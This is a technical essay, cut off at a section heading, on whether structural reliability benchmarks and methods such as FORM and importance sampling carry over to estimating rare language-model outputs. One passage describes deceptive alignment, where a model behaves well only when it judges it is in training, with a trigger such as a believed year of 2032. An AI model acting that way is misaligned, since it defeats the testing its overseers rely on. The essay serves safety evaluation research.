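# Reliability benchmarks and rare language model outputs: which benchmarking practices transfer

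## Two problems of estimating very small probabilities

Structural reliability engineering estimates the probability that a bridge, a pipe or a reactor component will fail when its loads, materials and dimensions vary at random. Good structures rarely fail, so these probabilities are small, and since at least the 1970s engineers have looked for ways to estimate them without an impossible number of simulations. They compare these methods on a shared set of test problems.

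More recently, researchers who study language models have taken up a task that looks very similar. A language model is a program that reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researchers want to know how often a given model will produce a very rare output. They have far fewer test problems than the engineers do, so borrowing the engineers' problems would be convenient, but whether it would be sound depends on how similar the two tasks are.

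### One form for both

Engineers gather everything uncertain about a structure into a vector X of random inputs, whose joint distribution they take as given. They then write down a limit-state function g, which is zero or negative when the system fails and positive when it is safe. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, define the failure probability as

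P(g(X) ≤ 0),

which equals the integral of the density of X over all the inputs that cause failure. UQTestFuns' *Test Functions for Reliability Analysis*, a manual page for a Python package of test problems, has an example from nuclear engineering. A simulation computes the highest temperature that the cladding of a fuel rod reaches during a disturbance, and the system fails if that temperature exceeds a regulatory limit. The limit is itself uncertain, because pieces of cladding differ in how well they stand heat, so it belongs in X along with the inputs of the simulation.

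Engineers don't know the failure region in advance. To find out whether a particular x lies in it, they have to run the simulation, and one run may be a slow finite element analysis. Moustapha and colleagues estimate that the more refined sampling methods need 1,000 to 10,000 runs, which they consider still too many for slow simulations. The field therefore aims to estimate the probability accurately from as few runs as possible.

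For language models, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start from a distribution D over inputs, a model M that turns an input x into an output, and a formal yes-or-no property C, equal to 1 when the output has the property. With x drawn from D, they ask for

P(C(M(x)) = 1).

To turn this into an engineering problem, let X be the model's input and set g(x) = 1/2 − C(M(x)), so that g is negative exactly when the output has the property. The conversion is valid, but this g takes only two values, so it doesn't indicate how close a safe input is to failure. In both problems, the quantity to estimate is now the mean of an indicator I(x) that is 1 on inputs that lead to the event and 0 on all others. That mean is a rare-event probability when the event is too infrequent to measure by ordinary sampling within the budget.

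### What plain sampling costs

The obvious estimator, plain Monte Carlo, draws N inputs independently and reports the fraction that lead to the event. Each draw contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, so a single draw has variance p(1 − p) and the average of N draws has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing the standard deviation by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(pN)), or about 1/√(pN) when p is small.

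Engineers call this the coefficient of variation, and *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives it in both forms. The product pN is the expected number of failures, so the accuracy depends on how many failures are observed, regardless of the number of safe cases.

If p = 10⁻⁹, a billion draws yield one hit on average, and the relative error is 100%. Reducing the relative error to 10% requires a hundred expected hits, or 10¹¹ draws. With only 65,536 draws, the formula gives a relative error of about 12,400%. In practice, the estimate is exactly zero in all but about one run in 15,000. In the remaining run it is 1/65,536, which is about 15,000 times too high. Wu and Hilton add that a string of zeros cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

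Importance sampling is a way round this. Write f for the true distribution of the inputs and choose another distribution q, the proposal, under which the event is more common. Then

p = mean of I(x) under f = mean of I(x) · f(x)/q(x) under q.

The identity holds because q cancels when one writes the second mean as a sum or an integral. It requires only that q give some probability to every input that leads to the event and has positive probability under f. In practice, one draws inputs from q, keeps those that lead to the event, and weights each by f(x)/q(x).

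A one-dimensional example shows how many draws this can save. Let X be a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and let g(x) = 6 − x, so that the system fails when X reaches 6. The failure probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If we instead draw from a Gaussian with mean 6 and variance 1, half of the draws fail, each with weight exp(18 − 6x), and the relative error is about 2.6/√N. A relative error of 10% therefore takes roughly 690 draws, compared with about 10¹¹ for plain sampling. The gain depends on the choice of q. If q gives too little probability to some part of the failure event, the rare draws from that part have enormous weights, and most runs underestimate the failure probability without any sign of a problem.

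### Random inputs and random outputs

The mean of an indicator leaves open where the randomness comes from, and for language models it can come from two places.

Wu and Hilton run their models at temperature 0, so the model always returns the token with the highest logit (the raw score the model gives each token). The same input then always gives the same output, and only the input is random. For example, the input could be a random string of tokens from Python code, and the event could be that the model's top prediction is "tree". This is an input-side rare event because it happens only when an unusual input is drawn.

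Deployed systems usually draw their tokens at random from the model's probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the continuation goes wrong. One of their examples of such an output-side rare event is an AI agent (a model that can issue commands to other software) that deletes important data in a very small fraction of runs.

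Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a test can miss if it ignores the randomness in a model's sampling. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An automated judge classified the answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. However, the same judge flagged an answer for only 17.9% of the requests with another model, Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000, at least on answers like Olmo's.

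Input-side and output-side events can be written in the same mathematical form. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on his work with Wu, remarked that a model's internal randomness can be treated as extra random bits in its input. The model is then a deterministic function of the prompt and those bits, so P(C(M(x)) = 1) covers both cases. The two need not be equally easy to estimate, because an estimator has to find unusual prompts for an input-side event but unusual continuations for an output-side event, and each token in a continuation changes the probabilities of the next.

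### Why anyone wants these numbers

Very small probabilities matter partly because of scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ per message occurs about 2,500 times a day, one with probability 10⁻⁷ about 250 times, and one with probability 10⁻⁹ two or three times, so the size of the estimate matters a good deal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may pass a small trial without incident and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

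The other reason is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which developers test a model and those it meets later. An event that is extremely rare in testing can become common afterwards, either because someone searches for the inputs that cause it or because the model generalises badly. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, singles out one such case in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. This is deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only if it concludes that it is. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to forge a convincing newspaper from 2032, but they can randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, until the distribution contains a few convincing newspapers,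 and then estimate the probability of a catastrophe under that distribution.

Someone in Hilton's audience asked why a probability under an ordinary distribution should represent an adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same difficulty, since someone has to think of the plausible situations in either case, but he was not sure this was a good answer. The doubt is fair, because a rare-event probability depends on both the model and the distribution. Even a very accurate estimate is of little use for predicting behavior in deployment if the distribution is wrong.

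### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

Comparing estimators requires cases with known answers. Wu and Hilton built a set of these, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same setting for a new estimator and a new scoring method.

The models are three small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on web text and code. Each has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long and come from eight distributions. One consists of hexadecimal characters, another of Python tokens with a colon always last, and another of English words in the proportions of ordinary English text. Apart from a few fixed tokens, each token is drawn independently of the others, so the English inputs don't form coherent sentences. Wu and Hilton developed their estimators on four of the distributions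 and finalised them before trying the other four, which gave qualitatively the same results.

The event is always that the model's top prediction is a particular token, called the target token. For each pairing of a model with a distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token was the top prediction. These frequencies are the reference probabilities against which the benchmark scores estimates. In 22 of the 24 pairings, they picked 256 tokens at random from those with a reference probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. In the other two, fewer than 256 tokens qualified, so they used them all. This gave 5,926 estimation problems in total.

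An estimator gets about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per problem. Wu and Hilton chose this budget so that plain sampling would almost never produce the target output. That holds for most of the probability range, but at the top, where p = 10⁻⁵, 65,536 samples have a 48% chance of including the target at least once, so the least rare targets are an easier test than the rest.

They acknowledge that the setting is artificial. Real prompts do not consist of independent tokens, and a developer worried about one particular token could simply filter it out. The behaviours that worry people involve long outputs or actions in the world. However, the benchmark defines the event precisely and obtains the answer by brute force, using about 10¹¹ model calls over the 24 pairings. That many calls would be prohibitive for a large model.

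### The argument for borrowing the engineers' problems

Engineering test functions take almost no compute to evaluate. If performance on them carried over to language models, researchers could sort good estimators from bad ones before making any model calls. The following argument that performance does carry over is a reconstruction, and none of the researchers named above presents it as their own view.

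1. One can rewrite the random inputs as independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the geometry of the resulting space is useful: the nearer a failure lies to the origin, the more probable it is.
2. Failure means that an informative score crosses a threshold, so the score of a safe case shows how close that case came to failing.
3. A simple change of the sampling distribution, such as a shift of its mean, reaches the failures.
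4. Whoever runs the comparison knows the true answer far more precisely than any of the estimates under test.

If all this is true of both engineering test functions and language models, an estimator's performance on the test functions should be a good guide to its performance on the models.

The shared form does not support that conclusion without the premises. The chance of a royal flush is also the mean of an indicator, but that does not make card hands a good test for choosing an estimator of bridge failure. The error formula for plain sampling and the importance sampling identity apply to cards, bridges and language models because they assume almost nothing. More specialised methods are faster because they exploit further structure in the problem, so a test function with that structure will overstate their performance on a real problem that lacks it. Missing structure need not affect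 every method. Without an informative score, a method that approaches failure through intermediate levels has no useful levels to follow, but importance sampling can still work if someone finds a good proposal by other means.

Engineering test problems fit the description well. The four-branch function, a common one, has two independent standard normal inputs and four separate failure boundaries. Of the eleven functions that UQTestFuns lists for reliability analysis, eight have two inputs and none has more than eight inputs. If the inputs follow other distributions, engineers can transform them and then look for the design point, the most probable failure in the transformed space. A string of 33 tokens from a vocabulary of 48,262 has no obvious geometry of this kind.

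The limit-state function also ranks the safe cases, in addition to defining failure. Yang and colleagues observe that classical rare-event problems tend to come with a score of this kind, such as a queue length or an option price, whereas "the agent deleted important data" is either true or false. Wu and Hilton's target tokens are an intermediate case. The model either outputs the target token or doesn't, but one can measure how far the token's logit fell below the highest logit.

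Shifting the mean of the Gaussian sampling distribution from 0 to 6 required changing only one parameter. Yang and colleagues note that classical changes of distribution rely on strong modelling assumptions and low-dimensional structure, and that a proposal distribution for a language model's outputs has to adjust the probabilities at every token, based on all the tokens before it.

Getting an accurate reference probability is mostly a matter of compute. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) takes its reference values from ten plain Monte Carlo runs of 10⁸ samples each. For a failure probability of 10⁻³, these billion samples give a relative error of 0.1%, and they take little compute when g is a formula. Wu and Hilton drew 2³² samples, about four times as many, for each pairing of model and distribution.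 But their rarest targets have a probability of 10⁻⁹, so 2³² samples produce about four hits and the reference value has a relative error of nearly 50%.

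## Design points in continuous Gaussian benchmarks

The argument for borrowing engineers' test problems starts from the premise that, once the inputs are suitably transformed, the failures nearest the origin are the most probable. Much of structural reliability depends on this premise, but many of the field's own test problems fit it poorly, and engineers have disagreed since at least 2008 about whether it holds in high dimensions.

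### From raw inputs to a distance

Loads, strengths and dimensions rarely follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so engineers begin by rewriting them. Let X be one continuous input and F its distribution function, so that F(x) is the probability that X is at most x. Write Φ for the distribution function of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. F(X) is uniform between 0 and 1, and therefore

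U = Φ⁻¹(F(X))

is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If the inputs depend on one another, engineers transform the first with its own distribution function, the second with its distribution given the first, and so on. The new variables span what they call standard normal space. The system fails in exactly the same cases as before, so the failure probability stays the same.

Transforming the variables to standard normal space can change the shape of the failure region. The Engineering Risk Analysis Group's *Reliability analysis examples* (2018), a set of six common benchmarks from the Technical University of Munich, includes a system that fails when a sum of exponentially distributed variables crosses a threshold. Its failure boundary is flat in the original variables but strongly curved in standard normal space.

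With n variables, the density at a point u of standard normal space is

(2π)^(−n/2) · exp(−|u|²/2),

where |u| is the distance from the origin. The density is the same in every direction and falls quickly with distance: at distance 4 it is 33 times lower than at distance 3. The design point u* is therefore the nearest failure, and engineers find it by solving a constrained minimisation:

minimise |u| subject to g(u) ≤ 0.

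The first-order reliability method (FORM) uses this point to estimate the failure probability. It replaces the true failure boundary with a flat surface through u*, perpendicular to the line from the origin to u*. Whether a sample lies beyond this surface depends only on its coordinate along that line, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 however many variables there are. FORM's estimate is therefore Φ(−β), where β is the distance |u*|. Engineers call β the reliability index, and they also convert any failure probability p to a reliability index through p = Φ(−β). A related method, SORM, fits a curved surface at u* instead of a flat one.

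FORM is exact when the boundary is flat. One of the Munich examples has g(u) = β − (u₁ + … + u_d)/√d, and its failure probability is Φ(−β) for every dimension d.

The Munich group searches for the design point with the Hasofer-Lind-Rackwitz-Fiessler algorithm. From a starting point, the algorithm replaces g with its linear approximation there, moves to the point nearest the origin where the approximation equals zero, and repeats until it stops moving. Each step needs one evaluation of g and one gradient, so the search takes little computation compared with sampling, but the result can depend on the starting point.

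A function that Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, use as a test shows how much. It has two variables, and g is the smaller of two pieces:

- 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond;
- 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond.

The system fails when u₁ reaches 4 or u₂ reaches 5, so the design point is (4, 0). A search started at the origin moves to (8.5, 0) and then back to (4, 0). FORM gives Φ(−4) = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, compared with a reference value of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. The same search started at (0, 1.5) moves to (0, 2.3) and then to (0, 5), where it stops because no nearby failure point is closer to the origin. FORM then gives Φ(−5) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about a hundredth of the reference value.

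### The four-branch function

Even a perfect search finds only one point, and some systems have several that matter. The four-branch function is the standard example. It is easiest to read after a rotation of its two inputs, s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and t = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which are again independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The function is the smallest of four expressions:

- 3 + 0.2t² − s and 3 + 0.2t² + s, which give two curved failure boundaries;
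- √2·(3 + t) and √2·(3 − t), which give two straight ones.

In the usual version, the system fails when the function drops below 0. Bect, Li and Vazquez (2016), in *Bayesian subset simulation*, lowered the threshold to −4 to make failure rarer. Their reference probability is 5.596 × 10⁻⁹, with a relative error of about 0.04%.

With the threshold at −4, the curved boundaries lie at |s| = 7 + 0.2t², so their nearest points are at distance 7. The straight boundaries lie at |t| = 3 + 4/√2, or 5.828. Each straight branch has probability Φ(−5.828) = 2.798 × 10⁻⁹, for a total of 5.595 × 10⁻⁹. This differs from the reference by about 0.02%, which is less than the reference's error. Almost all of the probability therefore lies near two design points, one on each straight boundary.

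At the usual threshold of 0, each of the four boundaries is at distance 3 from the origin at its closest point. Each straight branch has probability Φ(−3). The curved branches bend away from the origin, so each has only about two thirds of that probability, by numerical integration.

| | Distance, threshold 0 | Probability, threshold 0 | Distance, threshold −4 | Probability, threshold −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
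| Each straight branch | 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 5.828 | 2.80 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Each curved branch | 3 | 0.88 × 10⁻³ | 7 | about 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| All four branches | | 4.46 × 10⁻³ | | 5.60 × 10⁻⁹ |

FORM with a single design point therefore captures half of the probability at threshold −4 but only 30% at threshold 0. Summing Φ(−3) over all four branches overestimates the probability at threshold 0 by about 21%, because FORM does not account for the curvature of the curved branches.

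Lowering the threshold therefore made failure rarer and also cut the curved branches' share of the failure probability from 39% to 0.02%. Near the design points, the straight expressions change √2 times as fast with distance as the curved ones, so the same drop of 4 moved the straight boundaries by 2.83 and the curved ones by 4. The Engineering Risk Analysis Group uses a third version, with the straight boundaries at distance 3.5 and the curved ones still at 3, in which the curved branches hold about 79% of the failure probability. All three versions are called "the four-branch function", so a good result on it means little unless the version is specified.

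Importance sampling has the same weakness if its proposal covers only one branch. Suppose someone finds one of the two nearest design points at threshold −4 and draws from a Gaussian with variance 1 centred on it. The opposite branch begins 11.7 standard deviations away, and a draw lands there with probability about 10⁻³¹. In practice, 10,000 draws will give an estimate near 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ with an apparent relative error of 2.6%, but the true value is twice as large. An equal mixture of two Gaussians, one centred on each point, removes the problem. Kanjilal and Bect note that FORM and SORM can also be extended to several design points. But someone has to find all the points first, and with a black-box simulation there is no general way to know the list is complete.

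### What the standard suites contain

Breitung's 2020 conference paper, *MCMC Enhanced FORM Estimates and Subset Simulation*, criticizes the published examples for subset simulation, the engineers' standard form of splitting. He writes that they always have a simple structure and that success on them proves nothing about harder cases. The larger benchmark suites are more varied and include more than smooth functions with one design point each.

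The 2019 Black-box Reliability Challenge, a contest for estimation methods, had 27 problems besides a small tutorial set. According to its page of *Challenge problems*, the organisers wanted sets on which different methods would excel, such as problems with a single design point or with a differentiable function. In 16 of the problems a single function decides failure, and the other 11 allow for several. The formulas and reference values in *Reliability problems*, the contest's documentation, make it possible to sort them:

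| Limit-state function | Problems | With two variables | With more than ten variables | Failure probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth formula | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.031 |
| Formula with kinks or jumps | 11 | 7 | 0 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.36 |
| Numerical program, such as a finite element model | 6 | 0 | 5 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

Only 10 of the 27 problems are certainly smooth. Most of the kinks come from taking the minimum or maximum of several functions, as the four-branch function does. One problem has a jump because its formula changes when the third variable passes 5.

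Smoothness doesn't guarantee a single design point either. The smooth function 3 − X₁X₂ has two, at (√3, √3) and (−√3, −√3). Another problem, 12.5 − |X₁X₂|, has four, all at distance 5. Its reference probability is 7.65 × 10⁻⁷, and FORM's estimate from one of these points is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A third problem combines two boundaries, 4.5 − X₁X₂ and a curved one, and has three design points, all at distance 3.

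The documentation credits Breitung with the four-point problem and the piecewise linear function on which the search for (4, 0) can fail. He published both in 2019, in a paper of counterexamples to subset simulation. So at least one public suite already contains the kind of function he found missing.

The Munich set is small but no easier. Besides the flat boundary and the exponential sum, it has a system with two branches, a parabola with two design points and a four-branch function. In the set's last example, every point outside a sphere is a failure, so every point on the sphere is a design point. With two variables and a radius of 5.26, the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶, while FORM's estimate from any single design point is 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, about 14 times too low.

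Moustapha and colleagues assembled 20 problems, some from the same repository as the challenge. Eighteen are formulas, and two use a finite element model of a truss. The failure probabilities range from 3.14 × 10⁻² down to 1.32 × 10⁻⁷, and the number of variables ranges from 2 to 100. The team left out time-dependent problems and problems with hundreds of variables because these need special treatment.

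The suites are much less varied in size and rarity. In the challenge, 12 problems have two variables, 20 have ten or fewer, and only two have 100 or more, the larger having 225. Eleven have a failure probability above 10⁻³, which plain sampling can easily estimate when g takes little compute to evaluate. Only six have probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the range from which Wu and Hilton drew their target tokens, and none has a probability below 10⁻⁷.

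Test functions that work with any number of variables tend to have very regular shapes. Examples include the flat boundary and the sphere from Munich, and five functions in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023), whose failure surfaces consist of planes or spheres. That paper's method tracks the exact geometry of the failure region and works only up to about eight variables.

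### The objection from high dimensions

The shortage of problems with many variables matters because engineers doubt that design points are much use in them. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) warned that procedures that do well with few variables may become impractical with many. The same doubt applies to searching for design points inside a neural network, where the internal vectors also have many coordinates.

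When there are many variables, samples rarely lie near the origin, even though the density is highest there. A sample's squared length is the sum of the squares of n standard Gaussian variables, so it averages n, and the length is close to √n, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. With 100 variables, a typical sample lies near distance 10, while the design point may lie at distance 3. The density is nearly 10²⁰ times higher at distance 3 than at distance 10, but there is so much less space near the origin that a sample falls within distance 3 with a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻³⁴.

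When there are many variables, failing samples also lie far from both the origin and the design point. Suppose the boundary is flat and its design point is at distance 3 from the origin. With 100 variables, a typical failing sample is about 10.5 from the origin and about 10 from the design point. FORM is still exact, because failure depends only on the coordinate in the direction of the design point. For other boundaries, FORM's accuracy depends on whether the boundary is still close to the flat surface about 10 to the side of the design point, where the failing samples are. Their distance alone doesn't make FORM inaccurate.

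A slight bend is enough to show this. Let s be the coordinate in the direction of the design point and r² the sum of the squares of all the others, and suppose that the system fails when

s ≥ 3 + 0.005r².

The design point is still at distance 3, so FORM gives Φ(−3) = 1.35 × 10⁻³. With two variables, r² averages 1, and the bend lowers the true probability by less than 2%. With 100 variables, r² averages 99, so s typically has to reach about 3.5, and the true probability is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. FORM's estimate is then 5.5 times too high, although the bend in any one direction is unchanged.

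In *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008) used this geometry to argue against several established methods. They called the shell where the samples lie the Important Ring. According to the summary in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022), they argued that it is practically impossible to use the design point to choose a good importance sampling density when the problem is strongly nonlinear.

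In *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, Au and Beck had reached the milder conclusion that proposals centred on design points can still work with many variables, provided that the proposal's variance stays close to 1 in every direction. If the variance is exactly 1, the coordinates at right angles to the shift cancel out of the weights. If it is 1.5, each of these coordinates multiplies the mean square of the weights by about 1.06, so 99 of them multiply it by about 340. The two papers are compatible because the variance condition controls the weights but does not flatten a curved boundary.

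In the benchmark by Moustapha and colleagues, importance sampling used a Gaussian with variance 1 centred on the design point. It lost more accuracy than subset simulation did on problems with 20 or more variables. Because the variance was right, the more likely causes are curvature and poor searches for the design point. But the sampling ran on fitted approximations of g, whose errors also affect the results, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

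### Breitung's defence

Breitung, who worked out much of the mathematics behind SORM, rejects the case against design points. His 2020 paper examines the main example from Katafygiotis and Zuev. It has 1,000 variables, and the system fails when

x₁ + 0.025(x₂² + … + x₁₀₀₀²) < 20.27.

Katafygiotis and Zuev took the tip of this parabola as the design point. Breitung objects that the origin satisfies the failure inequality, so the origin is the nearest failure point and the tip is not a design point. In his view, this invalidates every argument drawn from the example.

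He is right about the definition, but the correction doesn't help FORM. The sum of the 999 squares averages 999, so the left-hand side is about 25 for a typical sample, which is well inside the safe region. Almost every sample is therefore safe, even though the origin fails.

The 2019 challenge contains a problem of the same kind with 100 variables, in which g = 0.1(X₂² + … + X₁₀₀²) − X₁ − 4.5. At the origin g is −4.5, so the origin is again the nearest failure and Φ(−β) gives a probability of one half, whereas the reference value is 3.79 × 10⁻⁴. The nearest point of the boundary, at X₁ = −4.5, is also far from typical failures, in which X₁ is around +2 and the other variables are jointly somewhat smaller in magnitude than usual. FORM fails completely here, and so would a proposal centred on that boundary point.

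Breitung's other argument is stronger. Valdebenito and colleagues showed in 2010 that SORM becomes less accurate as the number of variables grows, and concluded that design points lose their importance. Breitung answers that a poor approximation around a point shows only that a better approximation is needed. He also argues from asymptotic analysis that, as failure becomes rarer, the failing samples concentrate around the design points relative to those points' distance from the origin.

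That result holds for a fixed number of variables, and it has little bearing on the usual problems when there are 100. Failing samples spread about √n to the side of the design point, so the concentration appears only when β is well above √n. For n = 100, β would have to be well above 10, and Φ(−10) is already about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. None of the suites described here involves probabilities close to that small.

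His proposed remedy doesn't depend on the asymptotics. Let F be the failure region and L the region beyond FORM's flat surface, whose probability Φ(−β) is known. Then

P(F) = P(L) · P(F given L) / P(L given F).

One draws samples from L and counts how many lie in F, then draws samples from F and counts how many lie in L. Breitung uses Markov chains for both, in the form of random walks that stay inside the region. In the slightly bent example with 100 variables, F lies entirely inside L, so the denominator is 1, and about 18% of the samples from L also lie in F. A thousand independent samples from L would estimate that share to within about 7% of its value, which is accurate enough to correct FORM's estimate, which was 5.5 times too high. So the design point can be valuable even when FORM's estimate is poor. The remedy does not help when the origin fails, because there is then no small region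 of known probability to start from.

In a later paper, *Failure Probability Estimation, a Short History*, Breitung concedes that FORM and SORM become increasingly inefficient in high dimensions. But he maintains that newer sampling methods end up near the design points anyway, so one might as well start there. He returned to the subject in a 2024 article, "The return of the design points", which *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) cites.

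How much this matters in practice depends on the structure. *Rare Event Simulation* considers whether the response of a building or machine to a random force that varies over time ever exceeds a limit. Each time step adds at least one Gaussian variable, and the article describes FORM and SORM as inapplicable to such problems. Der Kiureghian (2024) does apply them to problems that vary over time in *Time-Variant Reliability Analysis by FORM and SORM*, but acknowledges that nonlinearity and the number of variables affect their accuracy.

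Alibrandi, Alani and Koh (2015), in *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis*, take a position in between. They accept that the samples lie in a thin shell far from the origin, but still find that FORM may work well in many engineering problems with many variables. They caution, however, that FORM gives no indication of how accurate it is. In the bent example, a search would return the same design point, gradient and β if the boundary were flat.

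## What happens when the inputs are tokens

Tokens, too, can always be rewritten as independent Gaussian variables, but the distances from the origin then depend on the order of the vocabulary list, which has nothing to do with the model.

### From Gaussian variables to tokens

The transformation U = Φ⁻¹(F(X)) works in both directions when X is continuous, but only from U to X when X is a token. To sample a token, we list the vocabulary in some order and let F(j) be the total probability of the first j tokens. We then draw U from a standard Gaussian and take the first token j for which F(j) is at least Φ(U). Because Φ(U) is uniform between 0 and 1, each token is drawn with exactly its probability under the model.

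*An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2022) applies the same rule to infrastructure networks whose components have only a few possible states. The paper points out that the mapping from U to states is not one-to-one. Each state corresponds to an interval of U, so the state does not determine U.

A string of tokens needs one Gaussian variable per position. If the tokens depend on one another, the rule uses each token's probabilities given the tokens before it. Language models also generate text from such probabilities, so the rule covers coherent text as well as the independent tokens in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The benchmark's longest inputs need at most 34 variables, fewer than some of the engineers' test problems have, so the number of variables does not distinguish token inputs from the engineers' problems.

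### How the numbering changes the answer

Suppose the input is a single token with three possible values, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. The system fails only on the least likely token, so the failure probability is 0.001. The table shows FORM's estimate of this probability when the failing token is at different positions in the list.

| Place of the failing token | Values of u that produce it | Reliability index β | FORM's estimate |
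|---|---|---|---|
| First | below −3.09 | 3.09 | 0.001 |
| Middle, after the token with probability 0.5 | 0 to 0.0025 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Last | above 3.09 | 3.09 | 0.001 |

FORM is exact if the failing token is numbered first or last. If it is numbered in the middle, the failure region begins at the origin and FORM's estimate is 500 times too high. The three rows differ only in how the tokens are numbered, so the true probability is the same in each.

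A fixed convention, such as listing tokens from the most to the least probable, would solve this here because the failure consists of the rarest token. In Wu and Hilton's problem, though, the failure is a particular output of the model, and the input tokens that cause it can be anywhere in the list. In a vocabulary of 1,000 equally likely tokens, two of which cause the failure, the failure probability is 0.002. The convention doesn't determine the order because all the tokens tie. If the two tokens are at places 700 and 990, the nearest failure begins at u = 0.52 and FORM estimates the probability as 0.30, about 150 times too high.

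Putting every token that causes the failure at the end of the order always makes FORM exact for a single token. But anyone who can do that already knows which tokens cause the failure, and can add up their probabilities instead.

Even this ideal order does not guarantee an accurate FORM estimate when there is more than one position. Suppose the failure requires a particular token of probability 0.001 in each of two positions, and both tokens are last in their lists. The true probability is 10⁻⁶. The failure region is a corner, u₁ > 3.09 and u₂ > 3.09, whose nearest point is at distance 4.37 from the origin, so FORM's estimate is 6.2 × 10⁻⁶. If the failure requires three such tokens, the estimate is 43 times too high.

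Finding the nearest failure is also harder. Every u within an interval produces the same token, so the limit-state function g is a step function of u. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. The Hasofer-Lind-Rackwitz-Fiessler search uses the gradient at the current point to choose the next one, so it cannot take a first step. Even if g measured how far the target token's logit fell short of the highest one, g would stay constant until u crossed into another token's interval.

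Methods that only sample in standard normal space remain valid, because the mapping preserves the probabilities. However, a random walk that takes small steps in u tends to move from a token to its neighbours in the list. Unless the list places similar tokens near each other, those neighbours may have nothing in common with the original token, so small steps offer no advantage over random replacement.

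### The structure that tokens do have

Some measures of distance between strings don't depend on how the tokens are numbered. The simplest counts the positions at which two strings differ. A string of 33 tokens from Wu and Hilton's vocabulary has about 1.6 million neighbours that differ from it in one token. Running the model on all of them would take 24 times the benchmark's budget for a whole estimate.

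Counting changed tokens doesn't provide an origin from which probability decreases, but we can use the probability itself instead. In standard normal space, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus |u|²/2, which is a sum with one term for each coordinate. When tokens are independent, the logarithm of a string's probability is also a sum, with one term for each position. The counterpart of the design point is then the most probable string that causes the failure, regardless of how the tokens are numbered.

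Unfortunately, the most probable failing string is usually a poor guide to the failure probability. Suppose that each of 33 positions holds one of 1,000 equally likely tokens, and that the system fails whenever the third position holds one particular token. The failure probability is 10⁻³, but each failing string has probability 10⁻⁹⁹, and all 10⁹⁶ of them tie for the most probable. For a flat boundary in Gaussian space, Φ(−β) gives the failure probability from the distance β to the nearest failing point. Strings have no such formula, because the failure probability depends on how many of them fail.

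Embeddings provide another way to define which tokens are near each other. A language model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and tokens that the model treats alike often have similar vectors. A search could move continuously through the space of these vectors, but the input distribution puts probability only on the vectors of actual tokens, and nearly all the points in between correspond to no token. A search that ends at such a point has to round it to a nearby token, and the resulting string may not produce the target output.

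Wu and Hilton use gradients with respect to one-hot inputs. A one-hot input is a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. It has a 1 where a token occurs at a position and 0s everywhere else. The model multiplies this table by its embeddings, so the target token's logit has a gradient with respect to every entry, even though only one-hot tables represent real strings. The difference between two entries in a row of the gradient approximates how much that logit would change if one token replaced the other at that position.

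A single backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) therefore estimates the effect of each of the 1.6 million one-token replacements. The estimates can be badly wrong because they use a linear approximation and replacing a token is a large jump. Still, they provide the information about direction that the step function in u lacks, and both of Wu and Hilton's input-search estimators rely on them.

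### Tilting each position separately

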